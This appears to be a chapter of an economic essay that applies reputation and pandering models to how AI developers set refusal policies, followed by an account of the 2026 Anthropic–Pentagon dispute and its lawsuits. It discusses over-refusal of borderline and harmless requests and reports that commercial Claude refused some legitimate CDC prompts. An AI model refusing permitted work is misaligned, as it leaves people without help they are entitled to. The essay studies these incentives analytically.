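The model's main condition holds for borderline requests, because a sensible policy refuses some of them and answers others. It doesn't hold when every acceptable developer would respond the same way. Observers learn nothing about a developer's bias when it refuses to help make a nerve agent or answers a plainly harmless question. Pandering should therefore occur mainly in areas such as security research and medicine, where the same question can come from a professional or from someone who means harm.

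An AI developer's diagnosis is easier to observe than the mechanic's. A customer can send a model hundreds of requests he knows are harmless and count the refusals. This comes close to observing the developer's policy directly, which would rule out bad reputation for that kind of request. The test doesn't work when the danger depends on facts only the developer knows, such as a recent rise in attacks that use a certain technique. Customers can't distinguish a strict policy adopted for such a reason from paternalism.

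An AI developer's customers can often leave, but this matters less than it does for the mechanic. In an earlier version of their paper, Ely and colleagues call it crucial that when customers stay away, later customers can't see what the firm would have done. When nobody hires the mechanic, he has no way to show that he is honest. An AI developer without customers could still release models, and outside testers could report what those models refuse.

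Ely and Välimäki's model has no such testers, and adding them changes the result. Suppose they publish how each release handles its category, whether or not anyone buys it. A developer that honestly refuses a fifth dangerous category then loses its customers only until it meets a harmless category and answers it, which shows that it doesn't refuse everything. Each new category has a one-half chance of being harmless, so the developer expects to lose at most two periods of income, or 2u. Pandering would immediately reduce its payoff by u + w. Since w is larger than u, pandering never pays, however patient the developer is.

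A second audience can serve the same purpose as the testers. When a run of refusals drives away customers who fear paternalism, it reassures customers who fear recklessness, and they keep buying. The developer therefore keeps making decisions that the customers who left can see, and its next honest answer can win them back. If each audience provides half of the developer's income, an honest refusal costs it at most u. This works only if each audience sees how the developer treats the other. If each saw only its own treatment, an audience that left would see nothing more, and trust could fail as it did for the mechanic.

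Both extensions rely on a bad type so rigid that a single answer rules it out. A real paternalistic developer would answer some borderline requests, so outsiders would need many observations to tell it from a cautious one. The developer would then lose more in total from each period without customers, and a patient developer might be tempted to pander again.

Several other conditions hold for only some AI customers. Individual subscribers resemble the motorists because each gains little from learning about the developer for the future. Large companies and governments buy repeatedly and can afford to investigate whether a run of refusals was justified. Developers may also face consequences worse than losing customers, such as a lawsuit or a fine after an attacker uses a dangerous answer. These can deter pandering toward permissiveness if investigators can trace the harm to the answer. A needless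 refusal rarely leaves such evidence, so the law gives developers less reason to avoid pandering toward caution.

No one knows what share of developers customers trust to make the right decision regardless of the effect on the developer's reputation. In the mechanic's market, that share had to exceed one third to guarantee that customers would keep buying. The model also doesn't allow a firm's type to change, which Ely and colleagues leave for later work. An AI developer may replace its leaders or its safety team between models, and customers would then have reason to give less weight to old refusals. That would weaken the case against an honest developer with a long run of refusals, but an answer that once cleared its name would also count for less.

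## When the firm moves to the middle or to the audience that pays more

In Ely and Välimäki's model, honest firms distort their choices so that customers will not mistake them for bad ones. A developer may also loosen a safeguard simply because another audience will pay it to.

### A second audience that pays for loosening

In the worked example with one audience, customers who trusted the developer paid it r = 10 per period, the safeguard cost c = 2, and the developer kept its promise as long as c ≤ δr. The following extension, which is only an illustration, adds a permissive audience that pays s per period to a developer it knows has loosened the safeguard and nothing to any other developer.

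Keeping the promise is still worth (r − c)/(1 − δ). Loosening brings in r once, because the safety-seeking audience has already paid, and s in every later period. Keeping the promise is at least as good when

(r − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ r + δs/(1 − δ), which rearranges to c ≤ δ(r − s).

At δ = 0.9, the developer keeps its promise only while s is below about 7.8. At s = 8.5, keeping it is worth 80 and loosening is worth 86.5, so the developer loosens even though the safety-seeking audience would have paid it more in every period. The permissive audience doesn't have to match the other's payment, because the developer also stops paying for the safeguard.

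When s is between 7.8 and 10, the prospect of losing trust still favors the safeguard, but too weakly to cover its cost. Above 10, the developer would loosen even if the safeguard cost nothing. Patience helps less than it did with one audience, because even an extremely patient developer loosens once s passes r − c, which is 8.

The threshold falls if some safety-seeking customers stay after the breach. If customers who bring in 3 per period are too dependent on the product to leave, the permissive audience has to add only 4.8. Price competition among careful developers would also lower the threshold, to 3.8 if it pushed r down to 6.

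In this example, a developer that the safety-seeking audience trusts keeps its full safeguard until s crosses the threshold, then drops it all at once. A developer that has already lost that trust stays permissive, because restoring the safeguard would cost 2 and win nobody back. Neither developer moves to the middle, because each audience pays either in full or not at all.

### Moving toward the middle

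Audiences may instead pay something for a policy close to what they want. Matthieu Bouvard and Raphaël Levy modelled this case in *Horizontal reputation*, a 2015 draft. *Horizontal reputation and strategic audience management* (2017) added several ways for a decision maker to manage its audiences. Bouvard and Levy published the paper under that title in 2020.

A developer's strictness can be measured on a scale from 0, where its model answers every borderline request, to 10, where it refuses them all. The permissive audience wants 0 and the safety-seeking audience wants 10. Each pays full price if it expects its ideal strictness, and otherwise pays less by half the square of the distance between that ideal and the strictness it expects. A developer at either end loses 50 from one audience and nothing from the other. A developer at 5 loses 12.5 from each, or 25 in total, so its income is highest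 at 5 if the audiences are equally large. In general, the most profitable strictness is the average of the two audiences' ideals, weighted by audience size. If the permissive audience were three times as large as the other, it would be 2.5.

The product's strictness is the developer's type plus its effort. The type is how strict the product would be without any special effort, given the developer's staff and methods. Unlike the types in the earlier models, it drifts over time, and even the developer doesn't know it exactly. The developer's reputation is the audiences' average estimate of its type. Effort can make the product stricter or looser, but the audiences can't see it. After they have paid, they see only a noisy signal of how strict the product was.

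With two periods, the developer makes no effort in the second because it has no future reputation to protect. In the first, it chooses

effort = δhε/(γ(h₁ + hε)) × (ideal − current reputation).

Here δ is the discount factor, and the cost of effort is γ/2 times the square of the effort. The audiences' initial belief about the type has precision h₁, and the signal they see has precision hε, where precision is one divided by the variance. When the audiences revise their belief, they give the signal a weight of hε/(h₁ + hε). A developer therefore makes more effort when it is more patient, when effort costs less, or when outsiders can observe its conduct more clearly.

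With δ = 0.9, γ = 1 and h₁ = hε, the multiplier in front of the bracket is 0.45. A developer with a reputation of 8 loosens by 0.45 × 3 = 1.35, to an expected strictness of 6.65. A developer with a reputation of 2 tightens by the same amount, to 3.35. Each caters to the audience that considers it more distant. In the 2015 draft's example, a newspaper investigates harder if readers suspect it of serving its advertisers, and less if it seems too impartial for its advertisers' comfort.

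The audiences can work out this rule, so the effort doesn't fool them. The developer makes the effort anyway because the audiences expect it. If a developer with a reputation of 8 didn't loosen, the audiences would take its strict product as a sign that its type was even stricter than they had thought.

This expectation can help the developer, because it wants to promise its customers a moderate product and has no other way to commit to one. At a reputation of 8, a developer that makes no effort loses 4.5 per audience because of its distance from the ideal. If it loosens by 1.35, the remaining loss plus the cost of effort is about 2.3. But when the cost of effort is low, the developer loosens too much. If γ were 0.2, the multiplier would be 2.25, and the developer would loosen to 1.25, which is farther from the ideal than where it began. Reputation makes the developer worse off whenever the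 multiplier is above 2/(1 + γ).

### Overshooting

When the relationship has no fixed end, the multiplier, written κ, must be the same in every period. It has to satisfy

γκ = [δ(1 − λ)/(1 − δλ)] × [(1 − κ)² + γκ²],

where λ is the weight that audiences keep on their old belief. The left side is the cost of responding a little more strongly to a gap between reputation and ideal. The right side is the benefit, which depends on how expensive future gaps will be. The last bracket measures that expense. It adds the distance that remains after the developer responds to the cost of the response.

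The equation generally has two solutions. The table uses the same numbers as before, with λ = 0.5, and leaves out the 12.5 that each audience deducts even at the ideal.

| | κ | Strictness if reputation is 8 | Strictness if reputation is 2 | Loss per audience each period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No concern for reputation | 0 | 8 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Moderate equilibrium | 0.42 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| Overshooting equilibrium | 1.19 | 4.4 | 5.6 | 6.6 |

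Both equilibria sustain themselves. A developer that expects to overreact to every future gap also expects those gaps to cost it more, so it works hard to close the present one. A developer that expects to react moderately expects lower costs and has less reason to hurry. In the overshooting equilibrium, a developer with a strict reputation becomes more permissive than one with a lax reputation. In this equilibrium the product ends up near the ideal, and almost all of the loss is the cost of getting it there, such as retraining the model and rewriting its rules.

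Bouvard and Levy contrast this with the bad-reputation models of Morris and of Ely and Välimäki, where concern for reputation pushes the firm in the wrong direction. Here it pushes the firm in the right direction but can push it too far. Patience makes the mechanic's problem worse, but it makes both of these equilibria more efficient. With less patience, at δ = 0.5, the overshooting multiplier would be 2.28 instead of 1.19, and a developer with a reputation of 8 would loosen to about 1.2. More accurate outside observation also improves both equilibria, although in the two-period version it can lead to overreaction.

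The moderate equilibrium seems the better forecast. Overshooting requires everyone to expect overreaction forever. If the last period is known, there is only one equilibrium, and in the example it approaches the moderate one as the last period moves further away. A large swing in a developer's policy would be weak evidence of overshooting, because a change in the audiences' relative size could also cause it by moving the ideal.

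The moderate equilibrium predicts that developers with opposite reputations will become more alike without becoming identical. It also predicts that a developer's reputation matters only relative to the ideal. A developer with a reputation of 4 is too lax when the ideal is 5, but if the permissive audience grew until the ideal was 2.5, the same developer would be too strict and would start to loosen.

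### Choosing whom to serve

A developer could also stop serving one of its audiences. Adding an audience brings in more revenue, but a single product then fits each one less well, and the average customer may want something further from what the developer naturally provides. Bouvard and Levy show that firms choose a narrower audience, closer to their existing reputation, when reputation works less efficiently.

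Suppose each audience would pay 30 for its ideal product, the developer has a reputation of 8, and its cost of effort doubles when it serves both audiences. The table leaves out the model's allowances for uncertainty.

| | Income from serving both | Income from serving only the safety-seeking audience |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate equilibrium | 30.4 | 29.0 |
| Overshooting equilibrium | 21.9 | 27.1 |

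A developer that responds moderately keeps both audiences, while one that overshoots drops the permissive audience. If an ideal product were worth less than about 28.6 to each audience, even the moderate developer would serve only one, because the second audience would pay too little for a compromise. By symmetry, a developer with a reputation of 2 would keep the permissive audience and drop the safety-seeking one. Serving only one audience therefore moves developers apart when they would have moved closer together by seeking a middle position.

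This choice is most harmful when the people a developer stops serving are still affected by its decisions. The 2015 draft mentions political minorities, who still benefit or suffer from policies that politicians design for others.

The developer could instead serve both audiences with separate products. Bouvard and Levy find that separate products are better than a single policy when reputation helps the firm and worse when reputation hurts it. In the example, separate products reduce the total loss from 29.6 to 17.4 in the moderate equilibrium. They raise it from 38.1 to 49.5 in the overshooting equilibrium, because they let an overreacting developer pander to each audience separately.

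The result assumes that a different team runs each product and that outsiders learn nothing about one team from the other's conduct. That assumption is doubtful for an AI developer whose products share a model and management. In Bar-Isaac and Deb's model, a developer with one type across all its products can earn less by catering to each audience separately than it would with no reputation at all.

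Delegation can also correct an overreaction. Bouvard and Levy give the example of central banks, which governments tell to keep prices stable even though monetary policy has much wider effects. A developer could hand its safeguards to a board with its own target in the same way. In the numerical example, the developer would ideally commit to loosening by 1.5, but a developer that overshoots loosens by 3.6. If a board overreacted just as much but aimed at 6.7 instead of 5, it would at first loosen by 1.5.

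Bouvard and Lévy's *Two-Sided Reputation in Certification Markets* models a certifier that sellers hire to vouch for their products. A reputation for accuracy attracts sellers of good products but can drive away sellers of poor ones, so the certifier's profit may be highest at a middling level of accuracy. A firm that AI developers hire to test their models might likewise have reason to be less accurate than it could be.

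### Pandering to a majority

The average of what audiences want matters when everyone's money counts, but a candidate in an election needs only a majority. *The Politician and the Judge*, by Maskin and Tirole, models an official who makes two decisions and faces an election between them. Voters think one of the two possible actions is more likely to be right, and the official knows which one is. A "congruent" official wants what the voters would want if they knew as much as she does, and other officials want the opposite.

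Suppose a developer takes the official's place, and its customers decide after its first decision whether to stay or switch to a rival. They think there is a 60% chance that a safeguard is unnecessary and a 70% chance that any given developer shares their aims. If the developer values keeping their business more than making the choice it prefers, it drops the safeguard even when it knows the safeguard is needed. It makes the right decision 60% of the time in the first period and 70% of the time in the second, when it no longer has to compete for their business. On average, it makes 1.3 right decisions out of two, compared with 1.2 if customers set the safeguard themselves and 1.4 if the developer could not lose them.

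If the developer values its customers' business less than making its preferred choice, it acts on its own judgment, and the average rises to 1.44. Customers then learn something from the first decision and can leave a developer whose choice looks suspicious.

Maskin and Tirole express this comparison as δ(G + R)/G, where G is what the official gains from making her preferred choice and R is the value of holding office. She panders when the ratio is above 1. With δ = 0.9 and G = R = 1, it is 1.8. If today's decision matters twice as much as usual, the denominator doubles to 2, the ratio falls to 0.9, and she does what she thinks is right. The model therefore implies that developers will pander more on routine safeguards than on those they consider critical. A developer that panders also has less reason to pay for safety tests, because it needs to know only what its customers believe.

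Pandering can stop if customers quickly learn whether a decision was right. Maskin and Tirole find that even officials who strongly want to stay in office choose the right action when voters are likely enough to learn quickly whether it was right. Snyder (2011) describes related work by the political economists Scott Ashworth and Kenneth Shotts, in which voters re-elect someone who made the popular choice unless it proves wrong, but re-elect someone who made the unpopular choice only if it proves right.

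Where safeguards are unpopular, a developer that loosens one needs only to avoid a visible accident, but a developer that keeps one must show that it prevented an accident. Commentators who sometimes make mistakes can increase pandering, because a politician may fear that they will wrongly criticize a sound but unpopular decision.

Snyder's main example is Earl Warren, who denounced a loyalty oath for University of California faculty. Seven months later, while seeking re-election as governor in 1950, he proposed one for all state employees. More systematic evidence comes from Shotts and Brandice Canes-Wrone, who studied 235 presidential budget proposals from 1972 to 1999. According to Newswise's *Presidential Responsiveness in Election Year Politics*, they found that presidents with approval ratings well above or below average were the most likely to take unpopular positions. By analogy,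 developers would pander most when customers were undecided about them. But this evidence concerns politicians, and a company that loses a close contest for customers still keeps many of them.

In this model, a developer panders to the majority of its audience, whatever its existing reputation. Developers considered too strict and those considered too lax both drop a safeguard if most of the audience thinks it needless, and both keep it if most want it. Because they act alike, their reputations don't change. The prediction fits best where a single majority decides what happens to a developer, as on a company board. In an ordinary market, a minority that pays well still affects what the developer does.

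In one version of their work on elections, Kartik, Squintani and Tinn find that candidates competing for votes exaggerate their private information rather than pander. *Information Revelation and Pandering in Elections* (2024), another version, describes the usual charge of pandering, that candidates do better by promising what voters already believe than by defending policies whose merits are hard to see. If developers exaggerated in the same way, one with mildly worrying test results might propose a much stricter safeguard than the results justified, and one with mildly reassuring results a much looser one.

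### A known opponent and an unknown friend

A developer can avoid the pressure to pander if its audience is already sure of its preferences. *Informative Cheap Talk in Elections* (Kartik and Van Weelden, 2017) shows that voters may prefer a politician who they know disagrees with them to one who might agree. In the paper's example, Richard Nixon, a known anti-communist, can serve voters better on whether to open relations with China than a more moderate president who fears looking soft on communism.

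Suppose a customer chooses a developer, which learns how dangerous a capability is and then sets a safeguard at 0 (light) or 2 (strict). Danger is exponentially distributed with mean 1, so most capabilities are fairly safe and a few are very dangerous. The customer's loss is the square of the gap between the safeguard and the danger. The customer and an unbiased developer therefore both want the strict setting when danger is above 1. A strict-leaning developer wants it whenever danger is above 0.5.

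The customer sees the setting but not the danger. The developer gains k times the probability that the customer assigns to the developer being unbiased. A strict setting is more likely to come from a strict-leaning developer, so both unbiased and strict-leaning developers avoid it more as k rises. In the table, gains are relative to a developer that never chooses the strict setting.

| What the customer knows | Danger above which the strict setting is used: unbiased / strict-leaning developer | Customer's expected gain |
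|---|---|---|
| Certain it is unbiased | 1 / – | 1.47 |
| Certain it is strict-leaning | – / 0.5 | 1.21 |
| 50% chance of each, k = 0 | 1 / 0.5 | 1.34 |
| 50% chance of each, k = 5 | 1.25 / 0.75 | 1.42 |
| 50% chance of each, k = 44 | 2.5 / 2 | 0.95 |

A little concern for reputation helps the customer, because it restrains the strict-leaning developer and barely distorts the unbiased one's judgment. When the concern is strong, both types use a light safeguard even against serious dangers. Once k is above about 27, the customer does better with a developer he knows to be strict-leaning, because that developer has no reason to hide its bias and so adjusts its safeguard to the danger.

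A strict-leaning developer may therefore gain by admitting its leaning. In one of Kartik and Van Weelden's equilibria, politicians who agree with voters always say so, and those who disagree sometimes admit it. Voters are equally willing to elect a politician who admits disagreement and one who claims to agree, because the admission, though cheap talk, persuades them that the politician won't pander. This equilibrium requires the direct benefits of office to be at least as large as the benefits of a good reputation. For a developer, the profit from winning a customer must matter at least as much as the customer's later opinion of the developer.

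Such candor helps voters only when their initial trust is moderately high, and it hurts them when trust is low. When some politicians admit they disagree with voters, voters put more trust in those who claim to agree. At low levels of trust, those politicians then have more of a reputation to protect, so they pander more.

The model thus predicts that a developer suspected of strictness will either loosen its restrictions to reassure customers or be openly strict. A developer suspected of laxity would either restrict too much or admit to being permissive, but the admission is less likely to win over safety-seeking customers. Kartik and Van Weelden assume that voters prefer a politician who acts openly on his bias to one who always takes the reassuring action. The assumption is plausible for a developer suspected of strictness, because a customer could easily prefer a moderately strict developer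 to one that never restricts anything. A developer suspected of laxity, however, reassures customers by restricting everything. If a missed danger could be catastrophic, a safety-seeking customer would prefer even that to an openly lax developer, so the developer would gain nothing from him by admitting its laxity.

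## Whether both audiences see the same conduct

Many of the predictions so far, above all Bar-Isaac and Deb's, depend on whether each audience sees how the developer treats the other. In 2026 a dispute between the AI developer Anthropic and the Pentagon showed both audiences the same set of restrictions at the same time. The lawsuits that followed revealed much that neither audience had seen.

### The two uses that Anthropic refused

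US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The main record of what followed is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from one of two cases Anthropic brought. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

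Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Pentagon officials that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do in surveillance. He offered to help them move to another supplier. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept the language. If the company refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps compel it to supply Claude under the Defense Production Act. On 26 February Amodei publicly refused.

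The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation, which he signed on 3 March, was narrower and excluded Anthropic only from supplying national security systems.

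The Pentagon said it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful uses, and Amodei replied that the two exceptions concerned broad areas of use, not operational decisions (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*).

Hours after the president's order, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified systems. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier told staff that he shared Amodei's red lines, according to The Online Citizen's *Claude stays No. 1 on US App Store*. He said that any military contract would exclude uses "unlawful or unsuited to cloud deployments", such as domestic surveillance and autonomous offensive weapons. The day after the announcement, OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified AI, including Anthropic's.

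Critics asked why the Pentagon would reject Anthropic's terms and then accept nearly identical ones from a rival. On 2 March, Altman announced amendments to the deal. One explicitly prohibits using OpenAI's systems to spy on Americans, and another bars intelligence agencies, including the National Security Agency, from using them without a further change to the contract. Altman said OpenAI had been trying to calm the situation but the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

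### What users did

Users reacted within days. Most of the figures come from Sensor Tower, a market research firm, or from Anthropic itself. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness* reported the figures for downloads and reviews.

| Measure | Change | Reported in |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT uninstalls per day | Up 200% on the normal rate in the days after the Pentagon deal (Sensor Tower) | The Online Citizen |
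| One-star ChatGPT reviews in Apple's store | Up 775% on Saturday, 28 February | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| Claude downloads on US phones | Ahead of ChatGPT for the first time (Sensor Tower) | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| New Claude sign-ups | More than a million a day in the first week of March (Anthropic) | O'Brien and Toropin |
| Claude's free active users | Up more than 60% in the year to date (Anthropic) | The Online Citizen |

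These figures show that many people noticed the refusal, but they are a poor measure of what it was worth to Anthropic. Most new users of a free app pay nothing. Anthropic also said that its paid subscribers had more than doubled, which is a better guide to revenue, but it seems to have counted from before the dispute became front-page news. The rise in uninstalls is hard to interpret without the normal rate. If one user in 1,000 usually deletes the app each day, tripling that rate for a week would remove only about an extra 1.4% of users.

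Publicity alone also raises downloads. Some people first heard of Claude from the president and may have installed it out of curiosity or to protest against him, without having a view about autonomous weapons. OpenAI announced its deal on the same day, so we cannot tell from the figures how far users were rewarding Anthropic and how far they were punishing OpenAI. This is also a single episode, in which the permissive audience was the US government just before a war with Iran.

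### The court cases and the money since March

Hegseth had used two laws to designate Anthropic, so the company challenged the designations in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, declined to suspend the other designation on 8 April and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September.

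Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). As of late November, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case, and the two sides had not settled. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive since 2018.

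The remaining designation affects other companies. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer advises in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that some federal contractors may have to report where they use Claude in government work and stop using it if the Pentagon tells them to. In March, the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin said it would look to other suppliers, while Microsoft said it could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defense. Another partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model on a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation.

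Estimates of the loss come mainly from Anthropic, which told the California court that the full set of measures could cut its revenue from defense contractors and related clients by 50 to 100%, and its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. By September it claimed the designation had already cost it billions in lost business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). No court has assessed that figure.

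Before selling shares to the public in November, Anthropic told investors that government contracts bring in less than 1% of its annual revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. It also warned that the dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases or demand extra contractual protection, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The sale still raised a record $81.3 billion, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

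So the designation did not shut Anthropic out of the capital markets, although nobody knows what investors would have paid without it. The year's revenue won't show the designation's effect either, because in June the Commerce Department restricted exports of two of Anthropic's newest models, and the company temporarily disabled them for every customer.

### One refusal, two responses

Amodei's refusal comes close to common observation. Both audiences saw it within hours, and one rewarded it while the other punished it, as models with opposed audiences assume. Both responses are rarely so clear.

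The two courts disagree, however, about what the Pentagon was punishing. Judge Lin found that it was punishing Anthropic for the publicity. The two restrictions had been in force for two years, during which the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance and praised Claude. The government's records contain no mention of a supply chain risk until the negotiations became public. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, the Pentagon's chief negotiator Emil Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here".

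The D.C. Circuit's majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic over its "refusal to assent to a contract term that the Department deemed essential" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). On this account, Anthropic's speech played no part in the exclusion.

What a developer should do depends on whether the Pentagon objected to the refusal itself or to the publicity. If it objected only to the refusal, it would have excluded Anthropic even if the refusal had been private, and announcing it gained the company customers without adding to the penalty. If it objected to the publicity, a developer may be able to keep a restriction only by keeping quiet about it. The safety-seeking audience then can't reward the restriction, because it doesn't know about it. None of the models covers that case, because their audiences care about a developer's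 policies and not about who else is watching.

Both findings may be partly right. Hegseth's January order required the disputed term in every AI contract, so a quiet refusal would probably also have lost Anthropic its Pentagon work. The refusal is a weaker explanation for the ban on other agencies' use of Claude, or for the attempt to stop military contractors from doing any business with the company.

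Those wider measures also go beyond the models in another way. In most of the models, the worst an audience can do is stop paying. The Pentagon threatened to reduce what Anthropic's other customers paid. In the example where a developer keeps its safeguard as long as c ≤ δ(r − s), suppose the permissive audience can also deprive a developer that keeps the safeguard of p per period of other income, starting in the next period. The condition becomes

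c ≤ δ(r − s − p).

A threat therefore has the same effect as an equally large payment. With r = 10, c = 2 and δ = 0.9, a permissive audience that pays only 0.1 can make the developer loosen if it can destroy more than about 7.7 of the developer's income from everyone else. A government that supplies under 1% of a developer's revenue can strongly influence the developer if it can scare off the other customers.

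### Whether OpenAI's amended agreement was a compromise

Anthropic's terms before 2026 were a compromise. They let the Pentagon use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, which the company restricted for commercial customers, but kept the two bans. The Pentagon paid for Claude on these terms until Hegseth decided to accept only "any lawful use."

If the Pentagon now sees no value in anything less, no compromise can last in Bar-Isaac and Deb's model, however patient the developer is.

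At first, OpenAI's amendments also look like a compromise. They moved the agreement toward what the safety-seeking audience wanted, and the Pentagon accepted them. OpenAI made them after a visible loss of users, which fits Bouvard and Levy's prediction that a developer makes an effort to satisfy whichever audience thinks the developer is too far from its preferences.

The content of the terms is less clear. The Pentagon wanted to be able to use the system for any lawful purpose, so if the ban on spying on Americans covers only surveillance that is already illegal, the Pentagon gave up nothing by accepting it and the safety-seeking audience gained little. The rule on intelligence agencies looks more substantial because it excludes agencies that might have lawful uses for the system, but the Pentagon and OpenAI could lift it by agreeing to change the contract. The amendments Altman announced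 concerned surveillance, although OpenAI said it had also sought protections against fully autonomous weapons.

Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in OpenAI's agreement were "safety theater", but he was describing a rival and later apologized for the note. Altman, who had an interest in defending his own company's agreement, said that OpenAI would work through the limits of the technology slowly with the Pentagon, "with technical safeguards and other methods".

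Farrell and Gibbons's argument that a second audience can make a public claim credible doesn't apply to OpenAI's public claim to have the most guardrails, even though the Pentagon was listening too. A permissive audience deters a speaker from exaggerating its strictness only if that audience might believe the exaggeration. The Pentagon had signed the contract and knew what it contained, so sounding strict in public didn't hurt OpenAI's standing with it. Users had reason to doubt the claim until they could read the terms.

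Other developers may find it harder to reach even this kind of middle position. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the D.C. Circuit, wrote that Anthropic's replacement would have to choose between agreeing to Hegseth's demands and risking designation as a security threat. The permissive audience sees the vendor's restrictions as the risk. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), published by the America First Policy Institute, argues that a vendor with control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations. An audience that treats any restriction as a danger will place little value on any compromise.

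### What remains hidden

The refusal was public, but much of the conduct behind it was not. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. According to the California court, the commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov only records a risk score for each prompt, and Anthropic does not see the scores.

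The two bans were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see the Pentagon's prompts. In the models, a firm at least knows its own conduct toward each audience. Here the Pentagon decided how to use the AI under terms Anthropic had chosen, so even Anthropic could not have told its safety-seeking customers whether the Pentagon was keeping to the bans.

A developer that offers a strict product to the public and a looser one to the government can look like it is catering to each audience, but the products can also differ because the customers have different needs. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. A public health agency has legitimate reasons to ask about dangerous pathogens, and a rule that is sensible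 for anonymous users can be wrong for its scientists. An outsider who learned only that the agency had looser settings could not tell whether they were a sensible adjustment or a concession.

Models offered only to selected customers are even harder to observe. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with strong cybersecurity skills, and offered it to chosen organizations for defensive work. It later extended access to government partners. The public knew that the model existed and what Anthropic said it was for, but could not test how often it refused requests, as people can with a public chatbot.

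Four sources can carry information from one audience to the other, and each has gaps.

System cards, the reports developers publish about a model's tests and safeguards, can describe how the model behaves. But testing the model will not reveal a ban that exists only in a contract, or whether the customer obeys it.

Outside auditors have the same difficulty unless they can read contracts and usage records. In Anthropic's case, the testers belonged to the audience that wants permissive conduct. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies evaluated each Claude model before using it, without Anthropic's supervision. Customers who want safety learn nothing from these evaluations if the Pentagon keeps the results to itself.

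Leaks spread quickly but mostly reveal what people said. Reporters described the negotiations in January and February using unnamed sources. Amodei's note to his staff, which attacked both OpenAI and the Pentagon, became public within a week, and the government later cited it in court. Public statements also reach both audiences. Foretek (2026), in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, reports that a think tank allied with Trump urged the appeals court to reject Anthropic's request, citing the company's own warnings about advanced AI. A developer should therefore expect the permissive audience to hear most of what it tells the safety-seeking one. It has less reason to expect that safety-seeking customers will learn how its models behave in a classified system.

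Audiences learn the most about a developer's conduct from court records. The California order contains the comparison of Claude's two versions, the emails between Amodei and Michael, and the evidence that Anthropic could not shut down a deployed model. These details are public because the parties fell out and sued. If the March negotiations had succeeded, most of them would probably have stayed private.

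Even after litigation, there is no agreed account of Anthropic's terms. In November Michael said on television that they forbid using Claude for "battlefield management applications" and "weapons development", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The California court had found that the company insisted on restricting only two uses. Michael may have had older or broader terms in mind, but a customer who heard him and had not read the court order would think Anthropic much stricter than it was.

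### Signs that both audiences can see a restriction

Whether a restriction is commonly observed depends on whether both audiences can learn exactly what it forbids and to whom it applies, including any exceptions for particular customers. It also depends on whether both would find out if the developer dropped the restriction or a customer broke it. For many restrictions, both audiences can learn the terms, but at least one would not find out about such a change or breach.

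| Restriction | Can both audiences learn the terms? | Would both learn of a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals by a public chatbot | Yes, by trying it | Usually, by trying it again |
| Anthropic's two bans for the Pentagon | Yes, since February 2026 | No, since even Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts |
| OpenAI's ban on spying on Americans | In outline, from Altman's announcement | Probably not, because the use is in classified systems |
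| Safeguards on a model for selected customers | Only what the developer discloses | Only if a customer, tester or leaker reports it |

A third sign is that one audience reacts when the developer changes how it treats the other. People who deleted ChatGPT in March were objecting to an agreement that did not change the product on their phones, so they knew and cared about OpenAI's conduct elsewhere. This is evidence against the version of Bar-Isaac and Deb's model in which each audience pays only for its own product, though it concerns an agreement that OpenAI itself had announced. If a developer quietly loosened its safety practices and customers did not react when this came to light, either they had not seen it or they did not mind. Only a survey or their own explanations could show which.

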